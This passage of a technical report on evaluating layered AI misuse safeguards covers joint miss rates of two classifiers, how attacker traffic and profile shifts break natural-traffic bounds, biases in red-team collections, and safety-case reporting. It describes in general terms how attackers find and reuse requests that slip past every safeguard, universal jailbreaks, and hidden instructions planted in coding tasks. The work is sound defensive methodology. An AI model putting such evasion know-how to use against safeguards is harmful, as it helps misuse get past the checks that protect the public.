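Bishop and Povyakalo work out what can be concluded from a failure-free test when the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in the test. They divide demands into separate classes. Class i received nᵢ tests, makes up a share pᵢ of demands in use, and has an unknown failure probability qᵢ.

A set of failure probabilities is compatible with the clean test if it would produce such a test at least 5% of the time, which means that the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ) to the power nᵢ is at least 0.05. The 95% bound is the highest overall failure probability that any compatible set gives under the new profile. Finding it exactly takes a numerical search. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a slightly more pessimistic formula by assigning all the failures to the class with the fewest tests relative to its use:

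bound = max(pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/α),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. If the test and use profiles match, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, which gives the earlier bound of 3/N. Otherwise the bound grows by a factor S, the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the tests. This is the M-fold bound applied to classes. It amounts to keeping only N/S of the tests and discarding those that don't fit the new profile.

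Their numerical example also has 3,000 failure-free tests:

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | New share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

When the profiles match, the bound is 0.1%. If ten percentage points move from class 5 to class 3, class 3's share becomes 51 times its share of the tests. The formula then gives a bound of 5.1%, and the exact bound is 4.0%. Only about 59 of the 3,000 tests still count. Bishop and Povyakalo warn that an earlier formula, which sums the squares of the shares divided by the test counts, gives a bound below 1% here, so it is unsafe.

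Extra tests can bring the worst case much of the way back to the original bound. With 300 more clean tests in class 3, the worst case is about 2.3 times that bound, because class 1 might gain the ten points instead. With 300 more in every class, which increases the total by half, the original bound holds whichever class gains the ten points. Protecting against small changes in many rare classes takes even fewer extra tests. Giving each of fifty such classes at least five tests requires at most 250 more, compared with the 4,600 that the basic 99% claim requires.

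Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, found a similar sensitivity in a model of faults in program code. In one example, a program has two branches of equal length, and testing sends 99% of runs down one and 1% down the other. If use then splits evenly, the bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold. If testing had split evenly, no later split would have raised the bound. A classifier has no such branches, so the factor of 17 doesn't carry over, but the example is another reason not to allocate tests purely by natural frequency. Bishop also shows field data from a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, and suggests that a move from field trials to full operation might have caused the drop.

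If the company knows only that no class will exceed a share p_max of requests, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires (p_max/target) · ln(1/α) clean tests in every class. An attacker can send only requests from one class, so p_max is 1, and a target of 0.1% requires 3,000 clean tests per class. Fifty classes would require 150,000 tests, nearly all on requests that rarely appear in natural traffic.

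### How few attackers it takes

A company might accept poor protection under attack if attacks are rare enough. In the three-class example, let a share ε of harmful requests follow the mixed attack profile while the rest follow the natural one. The overall joint miss rate is

(1 − ε) · 0.00076 + ε · 0.385.

The two terms are equal at ε = 0.2%. So attackers cause half of all joint misses once they send one in every 500 harmful requests:

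| Attackers' share of harmful requests | Overall joint miss rate | Attackers' share of joint misses | Attack requests in a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 0.096% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.2% | 0.15% | 50% | 6 |
| 1% | 0.46% | 84% | 30 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 96% | 150 |

At an attacker share of 1%, the stack blocks more than 99.5% of harmful requests, but five out of six that get through come from attackers. The natural joint miss rate, however precisely the company measures it, covers only the remaining sixth.

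The table counts every joint miss equally, so it doesn't measure the attackers' share of the harm, which could be larger or smaller.

The table is also based on the assumption that attackers draw a fresh request each time, but an attacker who finds a hole will probably reuse it. Suppose the stack receives 100,000 natural harmful requests a month and jointly misses 76 of them. An attacker then finds one request that gets past both classifiers and sends it 1,000 times. Attackers now account for only 1% of harmful requests, but the joint miss rate is 1.07%, which is 14 times the natural rate and more than twice the table's figure for the same share. A sample from the month before would not have predicted this increase, and an average over the two months would not match the rate in either month. The rate drops back once the company fixes the hole.

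### Three replies

#### Deployed traffic already contains attacks

Deployed traffic is never purely natural, because some of the harmful requests come from attackers. A random sample of it therefore measures the mixture that the stack really faces, which makes it better evidence than requests collected before launch. If attackers send a steady 0.2% of harmful requests, a large enough sample will give the correct overall rate of 0.15%.

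The estimate holds only while attackers make up the same share of traffic and use the same methods. If their share rises from 0.2% to 1%, the overall rate triples. At the lower share, a sample of 3,000 requests would contain about six attacks, too few to show how well the stack resists attacks in general. Such a sample also underrepresents skilled attackers relative to their successes. In the earlier example, an attacker who practiced on two copies needed only about two requests to the live system per success.

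How well past attacks predict future ones depends on who is attacking. Littlewood and Strigini describe a range from recreational vandalism by large crowds to single attacks by hostile governments. Crowds produce plenty of data, and forecasters often predict mass behavior well. Littlewood and Strigini consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible for a single government attack. A company might therefore forecast next month's joint misses caused by people who copy popular jailbreaks from a forum, but it could learn very little from the same records about a well-funded team that has never attacked before.

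#### Reweighting can correct the sample

If the sample has the wrong mix of requests, the company could correct for this by reweighting the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this for tests of AI systems. The tester models how often each class of situation will occur in operation, compares that with the class's share of the existing test cases, and weights the results accordingly. For the mixed attack, the company would measure the joint miss rate separately for plain, moderate and hard requests, then average the three rates with weights of 10%, 30% and 60%.

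The arithmetic is correct, but a natural sample contains too few hard requests, which now matter most. With three hard requests, the measured joint miss rate among them can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so the reweighted estimate is close to 0, 20%, 40% or 60%. The true value is 38%, but three samples out of ten give an estimate of about 20% or lower. If the company deliberately collected 300 hard requests, the 95% margin of error would shrink to about 3 percentage points, but those requests would no longer be a natural sample.

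Reweighting also requires classes that separate hard requests from easy ones. The company can't see θ, so it would probably sort requests by topic or style. If every topic contains the same mixture of plain, moderate and hard requests, reweighting by topic leaves the estimate at 0.076%, even if the attacker sends only the hard ones. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound has the same limitation, because it holds only if each class's failure probability stays the same when the profile changes. An attacker who looks within a class for the requests most likely to cause a failure raises that probability.

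A class with no examples can't be reweighted, because there are no observations to weight. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* estimates the failure probability of a class after t failure-free tests as 1/(2 + t), which is one half when t is zero. That value comes entirely from the prior assumption. A developer can treat it as a reminder that an untested class might be dangerous, but the actual joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

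#### The correlation, at least, carries over

The most modest use of natural data would be to take only the correlation between the two classifiers' misses from it. The company would measure each classifier's miss rate under attack separately, which would be convenient because the classifiers might belong to vendors who test separately.

In the three-class example, the natural phi is 0.18, and each classifier misses 49.5% of requests under the mixed attack. From these numbers, the formula for phi predicts a joint miss rate of 29%, about a quarter below the true rate of 38%. Other measures give worse predictions. Reusing the natural conditional miss rate of 18% predicts 9%, and reusing the ratio of 43 between the joint miss rate and the independence product predicts an impossible rate of more than 1,000%.

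Sometimes the prediction is close. In the example with classifiers A and B, built by complementary methods, the natural phi is almost exactly zero. When an attacker selects requests using copies of both classifiers, each misses 54%, so the predicted joint failure rate is 29%, and the true rate is 27%. But the company can't tell from the natural data which of these two situations it is in.

A limit on difficulty carries over better than a correlation does. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, consider two versions from one process whose difficulty function stays fixed while the profile changes. If θ_hi is the difficulty of the hardest demand, then

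joint failure rate ≤ θ_hi × single failure rate

under every profile. This follows because θ² can't exceed θ_hi · θ on any demand. With θ_hi = 0.8 and a single miss rate of 49.5%, the bound is 39.6%, just above the true 38%.

Bishop and Strigini also give a bound that depends only on k, the ratio of the highest to the lowest difficulty. For low enough failure rates, the joint rate is at most (k + 1)²/(4k) times the independence product. They illustrate the bound with about 3,000 programs for a simple problem, where the difficulty θ ranged from 0.10 to 0.23. That makes k about 2.25, so the joint failure rate can be at most 17% above the independence product.

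The company can't get these limits from its natural sample, and Bishop and Strigini say that engineers currently have no credible way to derive difficulty values for a specific safety application. If θ_hi might be 1, the joint miss rate could equal the single miss rate under the bound, and a second classifier would then add nothing. The bounds are also averages over possible pairs, so they don't limit the success of an attacker who can query one deployed pair.

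### What natural data do establish

Natural traffic is the right evidence for measuring false refusals. People who ask harmless questions have no reason to choose wording that a classifier will block, so a sample of past harmless traffic should resemble future traffic unless the product or its users change. Harmless traffic is also much more plentiful than harmful traffic. False refusals are easier to find than joint misses because reviewers need to check only the requests that the stack blocked. If a stack refuses 150 of 10,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, the rate is 1.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.24 percentage points. The company should repeat the measurement after every patch against an attack, since a patch may also block harmless requests that look similar.

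Natural data also show how the stack handles ordinary harmful requests. The 0.1% bound is meaningful for these requests if the sample is random and the reviewers judge it correctly. The same data can show whether a second classifier is worth having for such requests, as it clearly is in the three-class example.

A joint miss in the sample also gives the company a specific failure to fix. Even if the request that caused it is very rare in natural traffic, an attacker could find and reuse it.

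## Estimating joint failure under a stated attack profile

One guard model let through 3% of attempts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack but 19% from a different automated attacker, so a single figure can't describe both. A company can still make a useful estimate of joint failure if it says which attacks the estimate covers. One practical way is to sort attacks into classes and measure each separately.

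### Joint misses by class of attack

Nobody can measure a detector's difficulty function for every possible attack, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that people can usually estimate how often a detector misses each type. Let sᵢ be the share of attacks in class i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the miss rates of safeguards A and B in that class. Then

joint miss rate = Σ sᵢ · (aᵢbᵢ + covᵢ),

where covᵢ is the covariance of the two difficulty functions within class i. This is the formula for two methods from Littlewood and Miller, applied to each class and then averaged.

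The covariances are hard to know, but Littlewood and Strigini also give a bound that doesn't need them. Two safeguards can't both miss more often than the better one misses alone, so

joint miss rate ≤ Σ sᵢ · min(aᵢ, bᵢ).

Here is an invented example with three classes of attack:

| Class | Share | A misses | B misses | Both miss, if independent within the class | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
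| Direct requests | 50% | 2% | 3% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Requests framed as fiction | 30% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Requests in rare languages | 20% | 10% | 60% | 6% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 12% | 15% | 1.7% | 4.5% |

If the company knew just the overall miss rates of 12% and 15%, it could say only that the joint miss rate is at most 12%. The breakdown by class lowers this bound to 4.5% without any assumption about correlation, because A and B are weak in different classes.

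The 1.7% figure assumes that the two classifiers' misses are independent within each class. Littlewood and Strigini suggest choosing classes so that at least one detector is about equally likely to miss anything in a class, because a constant miss probability can't covary with the other detector's. They also suggest splitting classes by operating conditions, such as heavy or light network traffic. For a harm classifier, conversation length might be a similar condition. But if a finished classifier always gives the same answer to the same request, its miss probability is constant within a class only if it catches everything or nothing there. B misses 60% of requests in rare languages, and A may well miss some of the same ones. Until the company has run both classifiers on the same requests, it should use the 10% figure.

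A checklist of which safeguard "covers" which class would hide these miss rates. Littlewood and Strigini criticize choosing detectors by such lists, because a detector that can recognize a type of attack will still miss some examples of it. In the table, A would count as covering rare languages even though it misses one such request in ten.

### The worst class and the missing class

The 4.5% applies only while attackers keep to the 50/30/20 mix. An attacker who sends only requests in rare languages gets 6% of them past both classifiers if the misses are independent, and 10% if B misses everything A misses. The joint miss rate for any mix is a weighted average of the class rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The 10% is therefore the upper limit for every mix of these three classes.

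The company may spend its money differently depending on which figure it tracks. Cutting A's miss rate for fiction from 30% to 3% would lower A's overall miss rate from 12% to 3.9%, but the bound for rare languages would stay at 10%. Cutting A's miss rate for rare languages from 10% to 4% instead would lower A's overall rate only to 10.8%, but the worst class would then be fiction, with a bound of 5%. That would halve the best possible success rate for an attacker who can choose the class. The average still matters if most attackers are casual and slow to learn from each other.

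Neither bound covers attacks that nobody listed. If 5% of attacks belong to an unlisted class, both safeguards might miss all of them, and the overall bound rises from 4.5% to

0.95 × 4.5% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.3%.

If an attacker sends only unlisted attacks, the bound is 100%. Adding a class called "other" doesn't help much, because the examples the company collects for it may not resemble what an attacker invents next. The company has to name the classes its claim covers, and should have some of its testers look for new ones.

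The class rates are also estimates. If A misses 20 of 200 test requests in a rare language, its true miss rate on such requests could plausibly be between 7% and 15%. That range applies only if attackers don't seek out the harder requests within the class.

### What the measurement needs

To measure joint misses, the company has to show every safeguard the same requests. If testers attack each classifier separately, their results can be matched by goal but not by request. Suppose that for each of 100 harmful goals, testers find a version in cipher that beats A and a version framed as fiction that beats B. A table of goals would show both classifiers failing on all 100. But if A catches all the fiction and B catches all the ciphers, none of these requests gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that an earlier version of their own work made this mistake, describing separately attacked safeguards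 as failing on the same inputs.

Evaluators also have to run each safeguard on requests that another one has blocked. A live stack may stop at the first block to save compute, and its logs then don't show whether B would have also blocked the requests that A stopped.

In some systems, one safeguard decides what the next one checks. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 use a probe that reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. If both stages must catch a request to block it, a miss by either one lets it through. With independent miss rates of 10% each, this cascade would miss 19% of harmful requests, whereas a stack in which either stage could block would miss 1%. Overlap between the misses lowers the cascade's miss rate, to 10% if both stages miss the same requests.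 A company should therefore check how its safeguards connect before it quotes a joint miss rate.

The same requests should also go to the main model with no safeguards running. Otherwise, the safeguards may get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. On one target model, a probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed which ones produced harmful answers. The unprotected model also provides a standard for judging partial success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives.

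Attacks involve luck, so the testers have to repeat them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack several times on a model with no safeguards, the correlation between runs was only 0.62 on average. A single run could therefore make two safeguards look more alike or more different than they are. Repeating an attack on the same goals is also less informative than adding goals. With that correlation, three runs on each of 100 goals estimate the average success rate about as precisely as one run on each of

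300 / (1 + 2 × 0.62) ≈ 134

separate goals.

Even with good measurements of each safeguard, testers still need to attack the whole stack. An attacker can search for requests that get past every safeguard at once, and a safeguard that rewrites the prompt changes the input to the next one. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, 57% of attacks got through a stack of six safeguards, compared with the 47% predicted from attacking the six separately. Testers should measure false refusals at the same settings, because a stack that refuses nearly everything will also have a low joint miss rate.

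In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, judges sometimes sent an action to a human for review, and five conclusions reversed depending on whether this counted as a catch or a miss. In 50 of 112 batches, one judge ran on a different model version from the one requested. Testers should decide what counts as a miss before they start, and log which model version answered each request.

#### Effort and access

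A statement such as "the testers succeeded on 5% of goals" leaves out whether they worked for an afternoon or a year. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting, for each tester, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. These plots show whether success comes early or only after weeks, and whether it depends on one unusually good tester.

An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the number of attempts. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a secondary account of tests on Anthropic's models, gives success rates for hidden instructions planted in coding tasks. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking or external safeguards, the rate was 0.7% with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance, 200 attempts would succeed about 75% of the time. One explanation for the lower figure is that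 attempts almost never succeed in some cases but succeed fairly soon in others. We can't tell from the one-attempt rate whether cases vary this way, or use it alone to calculate the 200-attempt rate.

The attack profile should specify access just as precisely. A tester who sees the classifiers' scores has more to work with than one who sees only refusals, and practice on an identical stack helps more than practice on similar copies. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have at least as much access and information as the attackers they stand in for. For example, if the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the testers should have it too.

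### Biases in red-team collections

Many companies already have a large collection of attacks from earlier red-teaming. If a company runs its current safeguards on this collection, the share of attacks that gets through will depend on which attacks the collectors kept, who the testers were, and which safeguards they were trying to beat.

Collections of attacks often contain only the successful ones. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports a test in which 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced over 62,000 harmful behaviors, about one for every 29 attempts. Someone with only the successes could not calculate that proportion, and in their data the safeguards that the testers beat would miss every request.

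Keeping records of failed attempts helps, but testers must still choose which rate to report. Suppose they get past a stack of safeguards on all 100 of their goals, after an average of 50 tries each. The miss rate is 100% if they count only the successes and 2% if they count all attempts, while the success rate per goal is 100%. The 2% would be lower if the testers had tried more slight variations of blocked requests without success. For a determined attacker, the relevant figure is the share of goals reached within a given amount of effort. Successes alone are still useful for checking whether a patch worked, and each one proves that the stack could be bypassed.

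Testers who lack skill, time or motivation cause the opposite error. Clymer and colleagues note that testers may get bored, or may own shares in the developer and not want to delay a launch. They recommend hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them bonuses for success, and replacing those who do much worse than the others. They would also let testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers might.

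Even a capable red team is small compared with the public. Suppose ten testers spend 40 hours each on a stack and find no way past it. If people find ways through at a constant rate per hour of work, the zero-failure upper bound on that rate is 3 per 400 hours. After launch, equally skilled people might spend 10,000 hours on the stack in a month, and the test result is consistent with up to 75 expected discoveries in that time. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue throughout deployment.

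Old collections of attacks can also make the joint miss rate of new safeguards look too low. If the company has trained its new classifiers on last year's successful attacks, the classifiers will probably catch nearly all of them, and the joint miss rate on that collection may be close to zero. This shows that the patches worked, but attackers will have moved on to other requests. Even without such training, a new safeguard may happen to block prompts that exploited a quirk of the old one. To avoid fitting the safeguards to the testers' methods, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues allows training on red-team requests only through the same patching process that will run in deployment. The company could also set aside some recent attacks for testing only, but it would still need a fresh attack on the new stack to learn what an attacker can do after adapting to it.

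### How developers and institutes report their evidence

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The evidence may come from red-teaming all the safeguards together, red-teaming individual components, or running the safeguards on existing datasets. The Institute also wants third parties to gather or review the evidence.

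Developers could follow these steps using evidence that can't show joint failure, such as separate red-teaming of each component or an old dataset. The steps don't include measuring how often components miss the same request. The Institute later acknowledged in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that testing all the safeguards at once is often difficult.

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the Institute, give a more specific example: a hypothetical developer's safety case, which rests on safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates cases that rest on a model's inability to do serious harm from cases that rest on safeguards, which become necessary once the model has dangerous capabilities.

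Their main test covers all the safeguards except account bans, whose cost in time a separate team estimates. A harmful request counts as fulfilled only if the testers get a useful answer past everything in that test. So the curves do measure joint failure, but in hours of work per useful answer and not as a share of requests. The model then asks how much those hours would slow an attacker down:

chance of success after time r/Q + E(r), with safeguards = chance of success after time r/Q, without them.

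Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number the attacker would make per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. An attacker who needs 60 answers and requests three a day would take 20 days on an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 60 days. The developer combines these times with estimates of how long people would persist and how much harm a success would cause, then compares the result with a risk threshold.

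This may be more useful for deployment decisions than a joint miss rate. Safeguards with a 5% joint miss rate protect very little if an attacker can retry in seconds, but they may protect a lot if each failure risks a ban and each new account takes a week to set up. But the result depends on many expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Clymer and colleagues also plan for the case in which every safeguard fails at once. In one simulation with example parameters, someone releases a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer any harmful question as if it had no safeguards. The risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who can respond within one month has time to act. This reasoning works only for harms that take an attacker weeks and many requests. They leave faster threats as an open problem.

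Developers' documents also combine several kinds of evidence. A risk report that Anthropic published in early 2026 covers real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, threat intelligence and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It also discusses whether highly effective universal jailbreaks are available and how the company deals with them. Monitoring and the bug bounty describe different usage profiles, since monitoring can show what users send and a bounty shows what motivated people can find. Good results from one therefore can't make up for poor results from the other.

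System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain a similar mixture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of the model's safeguards, including new, harder tests. The system card *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) presents cyber evaluations and internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber task, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on the evaluations. If the classifiers miss a task, the stronger Fable 5 answers it. Standard evaluation tasks can measure how often the classifiers recognize openly stated cyber requests, but only the red-teaming can test how they handle disguised ones.

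Neither the Institute's five steps nor the safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes or requires a joint miss rate for separate safeguards. A reader also can't calculate one from a classifier's block rate on one set of prompts and a red team's success rate on another, because the two figures come from different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed report joint miss rates for experimental stacks, as does *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The latter is a good model for stating limits. It says that its figures describe particular collections of labeled actions, that no attacker adapted to the safeguards, and that an operator can't rely on the figures against an attacker who targets the requests every layer misses.

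### A model claim

Suppose the company with two classifiers has followed these recommendations. It could publish a claim like this one, with invented results:

> In September 2026, we tested version 4 of our two-classifier stack on three classes of attack: direct requests, requests framed as fiction, and requests in rare languages. For each class, we chose 300 harmful goals that our main model helps with when it has no safeguards. Paid outside testers worked alone for up to four hours per goal. They could query an identical copy of the stack and see whether it blocked a request, but not see the classifiers' scores or weights. They then submitted one final request per goal, and we ran both classifiers on all 900. Both classifiers missed none of the direct requests, 3 of those framed as fiction, and 9 of those in rare languages. With 95% confidence, the joint miss rate under these conditions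 is at most 6% in every class.

The attack profile is the set of the testers' final requests, so the joint miss rate is well defined even though the testers adapted as they worked. The highest observed rate is 3%, but the upper bound is 6% because 300 goals leave some uncertainty. The company calculates each class's bound at 98.3% confidence so that it can have 95% confidence in all three at once. The 6% bound then holds for any mix of the three classes.

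The calculation treats the goals as independent tests. That assumption is doubtful if a tester reuses a trick from one goal on the next, so the company should also publish the results for each tester. If one person produced all nine joint misses in rare languages, the bound is less reliable, and the company may have one trick to fix or one very skilled tester to learn from.

Supporting this claim may take 3,600 hours of testing. With 100 goals per class and three joint misses in the worst class, testing time would fall by two thirds and the bound would rise to about 9%. A smaller company might reasonably prefer that, but it should still describe the testers' effort and access so that readers know which attackers the 9% applies to.

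The claim doesn't cover other classes of attack, longer searches, attackers who have the classifiers' weights, or reuse of the 12 successful requests. Fixing the weaknesses those requests exposed creates a new version of the stack, which needs its own test.

The company can report its result on natural traffic next to this claim, for example that the joint miss rate there is at most 0.1%, but it should keep the two figures separate. To combine them into one overall rate, it would need to know what share of harmful requests comes from attackers like its testers, and neither test measures that.
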